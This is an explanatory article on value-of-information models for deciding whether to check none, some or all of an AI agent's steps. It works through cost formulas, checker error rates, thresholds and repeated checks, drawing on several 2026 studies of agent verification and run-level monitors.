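# Value-of-information models for checking some, all or none of an agent's steps

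## The decision and the quantities it depends on

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop to carry out a task. The model picks an action, such as opening a file, searching the web or editing code. The program performs it and feeds back the result, and the model picks the next action. Any action can be wrong, and a mistake may waste the work that follows or end up in the finished product. People who run agents can check actions along the way, but checks take money, time and attention, and they let some wrong actions through and stop some correct ones.

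Value-of-information models treat where to place checks as a decision under uncertainty. They compare the cost of a check with the expected saving from its result, which depends on how likely the action is to be wrong, how much an uncaught error would cost and how reliable the checker is. Depending on those numbers, the best choice may be to check every step, none, or a few well-chosen ones. The method comes from the business statistics of the 1960s, and factory managers had long faced a similar choice about which items on a production line to inspect.

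### Runs, steps and checks

Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, describe a coding agent's run as a task followed by alternating actions and observations. An observation is what the environment returns after an action, such as a file's contents or an error message, and the agent chooses each action based on the whole history. A step is one action or intermediate result, such as a tool call, an edit or a line of reasoning. On the 500 software-repair tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the two models they tested took about 46 and 42 steps per task without any checking.

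Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug in a function that parses dates. The agent searches the code for the function, opens the file, rewrites three lines, runs the program and reports back. Each of these is a step. The rewrite is a wrong step if it fixes the date in the bug report but makes the function fail on 29 February.

A check is any test of a step whose result can change what the agent does next. A unit test, a short program that runs one piece of code on known inputs, could catch the leap-day error. So could a second language model that reads the edit, or a human reviewer. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026), the verifier may be a model acting as judge, a tool run or any other resource-intensive source of a yes-or-no answer, and the method counts how often it calls the verifier. The decision about when to check depends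 on the type of checker only through the resources it uses and its error rates.

The condition that a check "can change what the agent does next" excludes some things that look like checks, such as an overnight test suite whose results nobody reads. Zou and colleagues also tried producing three complete runs and picking the best, but they note that selection at that stage cannot keep any single run from going down an unproductive path. Their own check works before each action takes effect. It generates alternatives to the proposed action and ranks them, and the agent executes the top-ranked one. Because this check doesn't classify steps as right or wrong, it has no hit rate or false-alarm rate in the ordinary sense. The simplest models assume a checker that either passes a step or flags it.

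### What can follow a flag

The response that takes the least work is to redo the step, which here means the agent rewrites its three lines. If other steps already depend on the bad one, the agent needs a rollback, which means returning to the last accepted state and repeating everything after it. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, include retries and rollbacks in a theory of the resources used to run the software around a model, and they count correctness feedback as one of those resources. They stress that an agent may commit a wrong step before anything can detect the error, and they construct a family of tasks in which no later signal reveals it.

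The agent can also ask someone. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, study agents that can ask the user questions before acting, and they count the effort of answering each question against asking it. Finally, the agent can abandon the step, or the whole run, and accept the loss from leaving the job undone. That is a poor option for most coding edits, but it may be the best one available for an irreversible action, such as deleting a production database based on a half-remembered instruction.

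### Three policies

The first policy checks no steps, so the agent runs to the end and its owner takes the losses. Uniform checking treats all steps alike and checks every one, every fifth, or some other fixed share. Targeted checking uses the budget only on the steps where the expected gain from a check is highest.

Targeted checking needs a way to choose which steps to check. This can be a fixed rule, such as "check only the edits that wrap up the task". Often it is a gate, a signal or model that takes little compute and decides whether a step gets the full check. In the system of Zou and colleagues, a small language model scores each proposed action. The agent executes high-scoring actions immediately and compares an action with alternatives if its score falls below a threshold. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* uses simpler gates,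 which rule out moves that break an explicit constraint and leave the verifier to judge whether a permitted move is correct. A gate takes some compute to run and can let through a wrong step that the full check would have caught, so targeted checking is not automatically better than checking every step or none.

Checking every step and checking none are limiting cases of targeted checking, which checks a step only if its error probability exceeds p*, the break-even value above which a check is worthwhile. The first case occurs when every step's error probability exceeds p*, and the second when none does.

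### Seven quantities

The argument depends mostly on seven numbers. The table defines each one for the date-parsing job, with a second model as the checker, and gives it a value for a worked example. The values are made up to keep the arithmetic easy and are not measurements of any real agent.

| Quantity | Meaning | In the date-parsing job | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error probability, p | Chance that a step is wrong, before any check | The rewrite fails on leap days | 0.05 on average |
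| Check cost, c | Cost of one check | The second model reads the edit | 0.5 |
| Error loss, L | Cost of a wrong step that nobody catches | A customer hits the bug and an engineer has to trace it | 20 |
| Repair cost, r | Cost of putting a caught error right | The agent rewrites the three lines | 1 |
| Hit rate, h | Share of wrong steps that the checker flags | The second model objects to 8 bad rewrites in 10 | 0.8 |
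| False-alarm rate, f | Share of correct steps that the checker flags | It objects to 1 good rewrite in 10 | 0.1 |
| False-alarm cost, F | Cost of interrupting or redoing a correct step | The agent rewrites lines that were fine | 1 |

The unit for every loss, including the computing used, is one ordinary agent step. An L of 20 means that an uncaught error is as bad as using 20 steps' worth of computing. Steps vary somewhat, because the agent rereads a growing history and so its later steps tend to use more computing than its early ones.

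An engineer's time and a model's computing bill can be compared on one scale under two conditions, which Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) give in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*. Both kinds of consequence must convert into a common unit, and the decision maker must value each additional unit equally over the whole range at stake. The unit need not be money. In their example, the director of a clinic choosing between an old drug and a new one could use patients cured to measure both the benefit of choosing well and the loss from further trials. A common unit seems reasonable for routine coding work, but not when a single error could ruin the firm, because people don't value ruin as a simple multiple of a small loss.

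Real check costs vary widely. Zou and colleagues assume that their small local verifier costs nothing to run. When they had the agent's own model compare three candidate actions at every step, a run cost between three and four times as much as an unchecked one. A c of 0.5 is between those extremes and corresponds roughly to a checker that reads less than the agent or costs less per word.

The repair cost r covers everything needed to get from a caught error to a correct step, including any second attempt. F is easy to underestimate. Setting it to 1 assumes that the agent redoes a correct step and gets it right again, which may not happen. Zou and colleagues observe that verification can make the choice of action worse at some steps. An agent that responds to a mistaken objection by replacing good code with bad loses far more than one step of work.

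### What information is worth

These quantities are linked by the idea that information is worth only the improvement it brings to a decision.

Raiffa and Schlaifer made this precise. They start with a decision maker who would choose some act on present knowledge. The value of each possible result of an experiment is how much better off he would be if he learned it and changed his choice accordingly. A result that leaves his choice unchanged has a value of zero. The expected value of the information is the average of these values, weighted by the probability of each result, and subtracting the cost of the experiment gives the net gain. They also split the total loss from any decision into the cost of experimenting and the loss from choosing wrongly afterwards. For an agent, the first part is the cost of checks, and the second is the loss from remaining errors plus whatever the agent spends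 on repairs and false alarms.

Ronald Howard's 1966 paper "Information Value Theory" develops the same idea using a company that bids for a construction contract, which goes to the lowest sealed bid. If the company knew its rivals' lowest price in advance, it would bid just under that price, or stay out if the price were below its own expected costs. The information is worth the company's expected profit when it can adjust its bid in this way, minus its expected profit from the best bid it could make without knowing the price.

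For a check on an agent's step, the test is whether any result it can return would alter the agent's next move. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) contains a proof of what happens when none would, for an agent that can either act on a stored memory or abstain at a fixed cost. The values in the table make the logic concrete. Out of 1,000 steps, 50 are wrong and 950 correct. The checker flags 40 of the wrong ones and 95 of the correct ones, so a flagged step is wrong about 30% of the time. It passes 10 wrong steps and 855 correct ones, so a passed step is wrong about 1% of the time. Now let abstaining cost 1 unit:

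- If a wrong step would cost only 2 units, the expected loss from going ahead after a flag is about 0.6. The agent should go ahead anyway, and the check was a waste.

- If a wrong step would cost 20 units, a flag means an expected loss of about 6 and a pass means about 0.2. The agent should abstain after a flag and act after a pass, so the check has something to contribute.

- If a wrong step would cost 200 units, even a pass leaves an expected loss of about 2.3. The agent should abstain whatever the checker returns, and the check was again a waste.

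If the checker is imperfect and abstaining loses little, very high stakes are a reason to skip both the check and the action, because a step that passes could still be wrong. A perfect checker removes this upper limit on the stakes at which checking is worthwhile, since a pass then leaves no doubt. The limit also does not arise in this form when abstaining is not an option, as with a task that somebody has to finish.

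Dong and colleagues applied the calculation directly to language-model agents. Their agent estimates how much the answer to each possible question to the user would improve its final choice, subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks the best question only if the result is positive. They compared this with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. These alternatives closely resemble no checks, uniform checks and a simple kind of gate. They object that confidence thresholds ignore stakes. In one experiment, a correct guess at an animal was worth 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis 10, so the same level of doubt ought to justify more questions in the second case. The value-of-information rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

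A rule like this depends on accurate probabilities, and models' estimates of their own chances of success are often poor. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, asked a model how likely it was to answer factual questions correctly without looking anything up. The average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the raw numbers close to useless. Refitting the stated confidences to the model's record on other questions reduced the gap to 0.029. So it may be possible to estimate p, but simply asking the agent is a bad way to do it.

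### A run of 20 steps

The worked example is a run of 20 steps with the values in the table. It is shorter than the runs in the SWE-bench Verified experiments, which keeps the sums simple. The steps themselves cost 20 units.

With no checks, the expected number of wrong steps is 20 × 0.05 = 1, and each causes a loss of 20 units, so the expected loss is 20 units. This doubles the real cost of the run. The expected loss depends only on the mean error probability, so it stays the same if a few steps carry most of the risk or if errors tend to occur together.

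The spread around the mean does depend on such things. If errors are independent, about 36% of runs contain no wrong step, 38% contain exactly one and 26% contain two or more. An owner who looks at a few unchecked runs could easily see no errors, or see a loss of 40 or 60 units in a single run, and draw the wrong conclusion either way.

Checking every step costs 20 × 0.5 = 10 units, and checking every second step costs 5, before counting repairs and false alarms. Checks can save at most the 20 units of expected loss, so no scheme that costs more than that can be worthwhile on this run.

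The example assumes a separate loss L for each uncaught error, so two errors give a loss of 40 units and three give 60. This fits a run in which the agent makes unrelated edits to unrelated files, each with its own bug to find later. It fits badly when the first bad edit already makes the task fail, so that a second adds little loss, or when one mistake leads the agent into several more. This simplification has to be dropped once errors carry forward from one step to the next.

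## What a single check is worth

### A checker that makes no mistakes

The simplest case is a checker that flags every wrong step and no correct one, so h = 1 and f = 0. Without the check, the agent goes ahead and its expected loss is pL. With it, the agent pays c, and with probability p it also pays r to repair the step. The gain from the check is the difference:

pL − (c + pr) = p(L − r) − c

A check is worthwhile when p is above the break-even error probability, p* = c/(L − r). In the date-parsing example this is 0.5/19, or 0.026, which is about one wrong step in 38. The average step in that run has an error probability of 0.05, so each check gains 0.45 units on average. Over 20 steps the gain is 9 units, because checking every step avoids 20 units of expected loss and uses 10 units for checks and an expected 1 unit for repairs.

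The break-even value rises in proportion to the check cost and falls as the error loss grows. If the second model had to run a long test suite and each check cost 2 units, p* would be 0.105, and checking an average step would lose money. If an uncaught error cost 200 units instead of 20, p* would drop to 0.0025. The statistician W. Edwards Deming reached nearly the same ratio for inspecting factory parts.

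The formula also gives an upper limit on a check's value, which an owner can calculate without knowing anything about the checker. Before subtracting its cost, a check on a step is worth at most p(L − r), which is 0.95 units for the average step. A check that costs more than this is not worth running, however accurate it is. Real checkers are worth less than the limit because missed errors and false alarms reduce the gain and raise p*.

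### The general formula

Some steps have no repair. An agent that is about to send a payment can go ahead, or it can abstain and leave the payment unsent. Call the cost of abstaining A. Without a check, the agent's best choice costs the smaller of pL and A. After a check it can choose again, with a better idea of how likely the step is to be wrong. This gives the general form:

value of a check = (expected loss of the best choice without the check) − (expected loss of the best choice after each result, averaged over the results) − c

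This is Raiffa and Schlaifer's construction with losses in place of gains. The formula for the perfect checker is a special case, in which the agent goes ahead if there is no check and, if there is one, goes ahead after a pass and repairs after a flag.

The option to abstain changes the value of a perfect checker when the stakes are high. If pL is less than A, the agent would go ahead without a check, and checking gains p(L − A) − c, which is the earlier formula with A in place of r. If pL is more than A, the agent would abstain without a check, and checking gains (1 − p)A − c because it lets the agent take correct steps it would otherwise skip. This gain doesn't depend on L, since an agent with a perfect checker never takes a wrong step.

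Before subtracting the cost of the check, the value in this formula can't be negative. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves this for agents that ask users questions, extending a result that goes back to Howard. An agent that picks its best action after each answer can always pick the one it would have taken anyway, so on average the answer itself can't leave it worse off. The proof assumes that the agent updates its probabilities correctly and has the same actions available before and after the answer. The coding agents that Zou and colleagues studied sometimes did worse at a step because of a check, which means that at least one of these assumptions failed. For example, an agent that treats every objection as correct isn't updating its probabilities correctly.

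### Why a fixed action gets no value

It is tempting to score a check by how much it lowers the expected loss of the action the agent plans to take. Yiqi Wang and colleagues, in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, show that this score is never positive. Suppose the agent will go ahead whatever the check returns. Its expected loss after the check is:

P(pass) × P(wrong given pass) × L + P(flag) × P(wrong given flag) × L

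= [P(pass and wrong) + P(flag and wrong)] × L = pL

The expected loss before the check was also pL. The two cancel, and what remains is −c.

Suppose a step has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a checker flags 90% of wrong steps and 10% of correct ones (h = 0.9, f = 0.1). The checker passes 82% of such steps and flags 18%. A pass lowers the probability of error from 10% to about 1.2% and a flag raises it to 50%, but the average over both results, weighted by how often each occurs, is still 10%. The check is useful only if the agent acts differently after a flag. Software that ranked checks by the fixed-action score and stopped when no score was positive would never run a check.

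Scoring a check by how much uncertainty it removes causes the opposite mistake, because that score is positive for almost any informative check, even one whose result the agent would ignore. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared two versions of an agent that asks a user questions before answering an ambiguous query. One version valued a question by the expected improvement in the final answer, and the other by the expected drop in uncertainty about what the user meant. With a small Llama model, the first reached its best correctness score, 0.553 on a scale from 0 to 1, after an average of 5.6 questions. The second asked up to 9 questions and never scored above 0.54, so its users answered more questions for a slightly worse result.

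### From going ahead to checking to abstaining

Wang and colleagues use the general formula to show how the best decision changes as the stakes rise. Their example is a shipping address that a user gave sixty days ago. An agent posting routine documents can use it without checking, but an agent posting something valuable should confirm it first. The chance that the address is out of date is the same in both cases.

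To see where the changes happen, keep the checker from the last example, with p = 0.1, and set A = 5 and c = 0.5. If the agent goes ahead after a pass and abstains after a flag, its average loss is 0.5 for the check, 0.18 × 5 = 0.9 from abstaining, and 0.01L from wrong steps that pass, for a total of 1.4 + 0.01L. Without a check, the average loss is 0.1L for going ahead and 5 for abstaining.

| Error loss L | Go ahead unchecked | Abstain unchecked | Check first | Best choice |
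|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 1.0 | Go ahead |
| 12 | 1.2 | 5 | 1.52 | Go ahead |
| 20 | 2 | 5 | 1.6 | Check |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 1.9 | Check |
| 200 | 20 | 5 | 3.4 | Check |
| 380 | 38 | 5 | 5.2 | Abstain |
| 500 | 50 | 5 | 5.5 | Abstain |

Checking is better than going ahead when 1.4 + 0.01L is less than 0.1L, or when L is above about 15.6. It is better than abstaining when 1.4 + 0.01L is less than 5, or when L is below 360. So the agent should check when L is between these two values, go ahead when it is lower, and abstain when it is higher.

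Near each boundary there is a band where the check could change the decision but isn't worth its cost. Below an L of 10, even a flagged step has an expected loss of less than 5, so the agent would go ahead whatever the check found. Between 10 and 15.6, a flag would make the agent abstain, but this saves less than 0.5 units on average. Between 360 and 410, the agent would go ahead after a pass, but the benefit is again too small to justify the check. Above 410, the agent would abstain even after a pass.

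The upper limit comes from missed errors, as in the date-parsing example. About one passed step in 82 is still wrong, and above an L of 410 the expected loss from that risk alone exceeds the cost of abstaining. A perfect checker has no such limit as long as it costs less than (1 − p)A, which is 4.5 units here. With the 90% checker, the middle region disappears if a check costs more than 3.6 units, the most the check can save at any level of stakes.

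Doctors use a version of this in which the stakes stay fixed and the probability varies. According to *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, Pauker and Kassirer set two probability thresholds. Below the lower one, a doctor rules out the disease without testing, and above the upper one, the doctor treats without testing. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* applies the idea to HIV patients in Uganda with suspected tuberculosis. If a patient is already very likely to have the disease, the probability stays above the treatment threshold even after a negative Xpert result, so the doctor should skip the test.

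The agent example works the same way, with abstaining in place of treatment. If L stays at 50, the agent should go ahead when p is below 2.4%, check when p is between 2.4% and 44%, and abstain when p is above 44%. An agent that is very unsure of a step may therefore have less reason to check it than one that is moderately unsure.

### When two checks are worth more than one

When L is 500, a single check has a value of −0.5 because the agent would abstain whatever the result. Suppose a second checker is available that has the same accuracy and makes mistakes independently of the first. The agent runs the first check and abstains if it flags the step. If the step passes, the agent runs the second check and goes ahead only if the step passes again.

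About 73% of steps pass both checks, and only about one in 730 of those is wrong. Checking adds an average loss of 0.91 units, since the agent needs the second check only 82% of the time. Abstaining adds 1.35 units, and wrong steps that pass both checks add 0.5. The total is 2.76 units, compared with 5 for abstaining without checking. The pair is therefore worth 2.24 units, even though each check has negative value on its own.

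A rule that looks only one check ahead would miss this and stop, because the first check alone can't change the decision. The gain also depends heavily on the checkers' errors being independent. If the second checker makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the second check uses more resources without adding information.

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz observed in 1984 that a small amount of information can be worth nothing. A signal too weak to ever change the decision maker's choice has no value, though a stronger one may have a lot. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, argues that this depends on how one measures the quantity of information. If the decision maker can choose what form the information takes, even a very small amount is worth something.

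When stakes are high and the checker is unreliable, an agent with a small budget does better to check a few steps thoroughly and leave the rest unchecked than to check many steps lightly. It could run both checks on one step in twenty, picked at random, which would give a twentieth of the gain from running both on every step and use a twentieth of the budget. Running a single weak check on every step would use more of the budget and gain nothing at these stakes.

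### AMV-Guard

Wang and colleagues built these ideas into a program called AMV-Guard, which sits between an agent and its tools. It evaluates only actions that change something, such as sending a message. A language model and a set of rules list the remembered facts that the action relies on. A statistical model then estimates how likely each fact is to be wrong from features such as its age and source. AMV-Guard computes the value of each available check, runs the best one if its value is positive, updates the probabilities and repeats. If no single check has positive value, it looks for a pair that does. When it finds none, it lets the action through or abstains. If a check shows that a needed fact is wrong, AMV-Guard has the agent make a new plan.

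The main experiment used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment with tools for things like contacts, messages and phone settings. The agent first collected and stored facts in a clean session. The researchers then applied one of ten conditions. In some, nothing changed or only an irrelevant fact did. In others, a fact the action needed had changed, and sometimes the available checks were noisy, contradictory or out of order. The agent worked from memory until it proposed its first action with consequences, and every policy had to handle that same proposal. The researchers ran each of the 640 test cases three times, with different random results from the checks.

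| Policy | Harmful proposals let through | Any harmful action in the run | Cases where the agent acted | Task success | Checking cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 66.7% | 68.8% | 100% | 68.2% | 0 |
| Always verify | 23.7% | 28.0% | 62.7% | 74.6% | 1.98 |
| Checks chosen in advance | 0% | 6.8% | 38.8% | 72.3% | 1.84 |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 7.0% | 44.2% | 73.9% | 1.22 |

Only the second column includes the 40 cases in which the agent had planned the wrong action from the start. All four policies carried out every proposal that was safe without changes. The harm rates are high because the researchers built most cases around a fact that was no longer true, so the rates don't estimate how often agents do harm in ordinary use.

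Always verifying had a task success rate about 0.7 percentage points higher than AMV-Guard's, or roughly four more successes in 640 cases, but it spent 62% more on checks and produced harmful actions in four times as many runs. Task success is a weak guide to harm in this benchmark, because "always proceed" succeeded in 68% of runs and did harm in 69%, so at least 37% of its runs both succeeded and did harm.

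The comparison with "always verify" is also imperfect, because some of that policy's harm comes from how it used the results of its checks. It ran checks until it had no usable ones or no budget left, then abstained only if some fact remained unknown or uncheckable. It never weighed the remaining risk against the cost of abstaining. The policy in the third row is a fairer comparison because it had the same probabilities and check costs as AMV-Guard but fixed its checks beforehand. Compared with that policy, AMV-Guard saved 34% on checks, with slightly more harm over the whole run and slightly higher task success.

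Results with other models and tasks were more mixed:

- With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent, AMV-Guard again let no harmful proposals through and spent only 0.79 on checks per case. But its task success was 70.2%, below both "always verify" at 79.8% and "always proceed" at 77.2%.

- On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, the researchers used only the part of AMV-Guard that decides whether to check. Task success was 35.5% with "always proceed", 28% with AMV-Guard and 11% with "always verify". Harmful actions occurred in 19.5%, 10% and 8.5% of runs.

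The AppWorld numbers come from only 100 tasks, each run with accurate and with outdated memories, and are very uncertain. If they are right, AMV-Guard reduced task success by 7.5 points and harm by 9.5 points. That is worthwhile only if a harmful action is at least 0.8 times as bad as a failed task, even before counting the cost of the checks. Checking everything looked good on ToolSandbox but terrible on AppWorld, where its checks cost 5.6 per case and it acted in only 37% of cases.

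One of the smaller experiments tests the theory more directly by changing only the size of the loss and keeping the action and the memory fixed. AMV-Guard checked 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. At the high level it let no harmful actions through, while a version that ignored the loss let them through in 64.2% of cases. At the medium level AMV-Guard also let them through in 64.2% of cases, because under its rule those losses were too small to justify more checks. Checking increased with the loss across the three levels, but the levels don't reach the point where it should fall again.

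The other experiment switched off the search for pairs of checks, using the development data on which the system was tuned. AMV-Guard carried out 17% of the safe proposals without the search and all of them with it, when it still let nothing harmful through. The search raised average spending on checks from 0.06 to 1.21. In these cases, valuing checks one at a time mostly led the program to run no checks and abstain. This can happen when an action relies on two doubtful facts, since confirming either one leaves the other in doubt.

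When Wang and colleagues replaced the fitted probabilities with the raw confidence scores, the program ran no checks and let through harmful proposals in 66% of cases, about the same as with no gate.

### Asking the user a question

The same formula applies to asking the user a question, with the possible answers replacing "pass" and "flag" and the effort of answering replacing c. Dong and colleagues have the model list what the user might want and assign each possibility a probability. For each question it could ask, the model simulates the possible answers, revises the probabilities and works out the best action for each answer. To keep this manageable, they allow only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

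One of their example dialogues shows the effect of stakes. In the animal-guessing game, the value-of-information rule stopped after eight questions with the right answer, an alpaca. A rule that asked until the model was 90% confident would have continued to the seventeenth question and given the same answer. In the medical version, where the stakes were higher, the confidence rule stopped at the ninth question with a wrong diagnosis, while the value-of-information rule continued until the thirteenth.

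The rule did worse when questions had a high cost. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, Dong and colleagues varied the cost of a question from 0.01 to 0.20. The rule beat the best tuned alternative at the three lowest costs, by up to 1.36 points. At a cost of 0.10 it lost by 0.90 points. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while the best policy, asking nothing, scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates would have stopped asking, so the model probably overestimated what the answers would be worth.

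A question can also have value without giving the agent any new facts. According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), the answer must change the agent's beliefs, its authorization or the value of its later actions. A user who replies "yes, you may delete it" might tell the agent nothing new about the file, but the reply authorizes an action that wasn't allowed before.

Sometimes the agent can act first and let the user correct it. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues included this option in their calculation, their agent relied more on corrections and asked fewer questions. With the small Llama model, it needed 3.6 questions and corrections per conversation for a correctness score of 0.57, while the version that tried to reduce uncertainty needed 6.9 for a score of 0.58. Similarly, if a mistake in a step will soon be noticed and is easy to undo, L is small and checking the step beforehand prevents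 little loss.

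## Missed errors and false alarms

### The net value of acting on a flag

Suppose the checker is imperfect, and the agent goes ahead when a step passes and redoes it when the checker flags it. A checked step then has four possible outcomes, listed here with the values from the 20-step example.

| Outcome | Probability | In the example | Cost besides the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and flagged | p·h | 0.04 | r = 1 |
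| Wrong and passed | p(1 − h) | 0.01 | L = 20 |
| Correct and flagged | (1 − p)f | 0.095 | F = 1 |
| Correct and passed | (1 − p)(1 − f) | 0.855 | 0 |

Without a check, the expected loss is pL. Subtracting the expected cost with the check gives:

net value = p·h(L − r) − (1 − p)f·F − c

The first term is the saving on wrong steps that the checker catches, and the second is the loss from false alarms. With h = 1 and f = 0, the formula reduces to the one for a perfect checker. In the example, the net value is 0.76 − 0.095 − 0.5 = 0.165 units per step, or 3.3 units over the run, compared with 9 units for a perfect checker. Missed errors account for about two thirds of the shortfall and false alarms for the rest.

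Setting the net value to zero gives the break-even error probability:

p* = (c + fF) / (h(L − r) + fF)

The imperfect checker is worth using only when a step's probability of error is above 0.6/15.3, or 0.039, compared with 0.026 for the perfect checker. A step that is wrong one time in 30 is therefore worth checking with the perfect checker but not with the imperfect one.

The same equation gives the highest false-alarm rate at which the check still pays:

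highest f = (p·h(L − r) − c) / ((1 − p)F)

For the average step, this limit on the false-alarm rate is 0.26/0.95, or 27%, well above the example checker's 10%. But the limit is inversely proportional to F, the cost of a false alarm. If F is 10 units instead of 1, the limit drops to 2.7%, and the checker loses an average of 0.69 units per step it checks.

An F of 10 is plausible because the redo can go wrong. If the redo takes one unit of work and fails as often as any other step, F is 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2, and the limit falls to 14%. F reaches 10 if the agent replaces good work with bad on 45% of false alarms.

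When F is 10, the agent does better by ignoring the flag. A flagged step in the example is wrong about 30% of the time, so redoing it saves about 0.30 × 19 = 5.7 units on average and loses about 0.70 × 10 = 7 units. In general, redoing a flagged step is worthwhile only if its probability of being wrong, given the flag, is above F/(L − r + F). This threshold is 5% when F = 1 and about 34% when F = 10. If no flag raises the probability above the threshold, the value of the check is −c.

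### Where to set the alarm threshold

Many checkers produce a score, and the owner sets the threshold above which the checker flags a step. A lower threshold catches more wrong steps but also flags more correct ones. Plotting h against f for every threshold gives a curve, usually called the ROC curve, which rises steeply at first and then flattens.

The check cost c doesn't affect the choice of threshold, because the agent pays it whatever the score turns out to be. Lowering the threshold slightly is worthwhile as long as the extra wrong steps caught, each worth L − r, save more than the extra false alarms cost. The best threshold is the point where the two are equal, which is where the curve has this slope:

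slope = (1 − p)F / (p(L − r))

With the example's costs, the slope is 5.2 when p = 0.01, 1.0 when p = 0.05 and 0.20 when p = 0.21. A steep slope corresponds to a point near the start of the curve, where the threshold is strict and the checker flags few steps. The same checker therefore needs a stricter threshold on safe steps than on risky ones.

Suppose the checker's hit rate h and false alarm rate f follow the curve h = f^0.097, which passes through the example's 80% hits and 10% false alarms. The last two columns give the value per step before subtracting c.

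| Error probability p | Best false-alarm rate | Hit rate there | Value at the best threshold | Value at f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.2% | 65% | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 7.5% | 78% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.21 | 45% | 93% | 3.34 | 3.11 |

On an average step, fine-tuning the threshold gains almost nothing. On a step with a 1% risk, the strict threshold doubles the value to 0.11, which is still far below the check cost of 0.5, so the check isn't worth running at any threshold. The strict threshold is useful only for a check that costs very little, such as a short script. On the risky step, the best policy redoes almost half of the correct steps, because a redo costs 1 unit here and a missed error costs 20.

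If the score is an accurate probability of error that already accounts for how risky the step was beforehand, the agent can use the threshold F/(L − r + F) given above for every step. The threshold has to change between steps only when the score reflects what the checker found in the step but not the prior risk.

### Repeating the check

An agent can lower its error rate further by checking a step several times. Zhao and colleagues work out what happens when it drafts a step, runs t checks on the draft, and starts again from scratch if any of them flags it. The agent moves on only when a draft passes all t checks. Their theorem assumes that attempts are independent, that the checks of one draft err independently once it is known whether the draft is right, and that every attempt pays for all t checks. In terms of h and f:

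- A draft is correct and passes with probability a = (1 − p)(1 − f)^t.
- A draft is wrong and passes with probability b = p(1 − h)^t.
- The accepted draft is wrong with probability b/(a + b).
- The agent needs 1/(a + b) attempts on average.

Each additional check multiplies the odds that an accepted step is wrong by (1 − h)/(1 − f). This factor is below 1 only if h exceeds f, so repeating a check that flags correct steps as often as wrong ones uses resources without lowering the odds. In the example, the factor is 0.2/0.9, or 0.22.

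| Checks per draft | Accepted steps that are wrong | Attempts per step | Chance of an accepted error in 20 steps | Total cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1 | 64% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.16 | 21% | 1.97 |
| 2 | 0.26% | 1.30 | 5% | 2.64 |
| 3 | 0.06% | 1.44 | 1% | 3.62 |

The total cost is the sum of drafting, checks and the expected loss from accepted errors, with L = 20. A second check cuts accepted errors by more than three quarters, but it rejects another tenth of the correct drafts that passed the first and adds 0.67 units to the total. One check is better than none when L is above about 19, two are better than one when L is above 96, and a third lowers the total only when L is above about 500.

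The gain from a single check here is only about 0.035 units, compared with 0.165 from the earlier formula. The earlier values of r and F assumed that a redo takes 1 unit and always succeeds. In the theorem, a redo is another full attempt, which needs its own check and may also be wrong, so r and F are both 1.97. Owners who count only one more model call in r and F will overestimate the gain from checking.

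Zhao and colleagues measured some of these quantities with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps. The model made an error in 4.9% of steps, close to the example's 5%, but its yes-or-no checks used 87.4% as many tokens as solving calls. With that token ratio and the example's other values, p* is 6.4%, so checking an average step would not be worthwhile. They also found that error rates varied sharply between different points in a chain, so a single p describes the data poorly. The checks may also not be independent.

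### False alarms over a whole run

The analysis so far assumes that a false alarm leads the agent to redo one step. Some checkers, often called monitors, check a whole run and stop or restart it when they raise an alarm. For a monitor, the relevant false-alarm rate is the chance that it raises an alarm at any point in a successful run.

The chance of at least one false alarm grows quickly with the length of the run. If a monitor has a 10% chance of a false alarm at each step, independently, it will interrupt 88% of good 20-step runs. Interrupting only 10% of them would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per step. If false alarms cluster in the same runs, fewer runs are interrupted, but the per-step rate alone isn't enough to calculate how many.

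Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, avoid the problem by setting the threshold on whole runs. They start with past runs whose outcomes are known, with a verifier's score after every step. On one part of this data, they train a simple classifier to estimate how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. They recompute this ratio after each step. From the other part, they take only the successful runs and record the highest ratio each one reached.

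A successful run sets off a false alarm exactly when its highest ratio exceeds the threshold. So if 90% of successful runs have a highest ratio below the threshold, at most 10% of successful runs set off a false alarm, regardless of how long the runs are or how their scores depend on one another.

The sample of past runs may be unrepresentative by chance, so the method adds a margin. For a 10% limit that holds with 95% confidence, an owner with 100 successful runs would set the threshold at the fifth-highest of the 100 maxima, instead of roughly the tenth-highest. At that confidence, the method needs at least 29 successful runs for a 10% limit and 299 for a 1% limit. With fewer runs than the chosen limit requires, it never raises an alarm.

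This procedure would be needed even if the verifier's probabilities were accurate. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example in which the score equals the true probability of success, which is 0.5% for 99% of runs and 50% for the remaining 1%. An owner who wants at most 1% false alarms might stop every run that scores below 1%. Out of 100,000 runs, 495 low-scoring runs and 500 high-scoring runs would succeed if none were stopped. The rule stops 495 of those 995 runs, so its false-alarm rate is about 50%.

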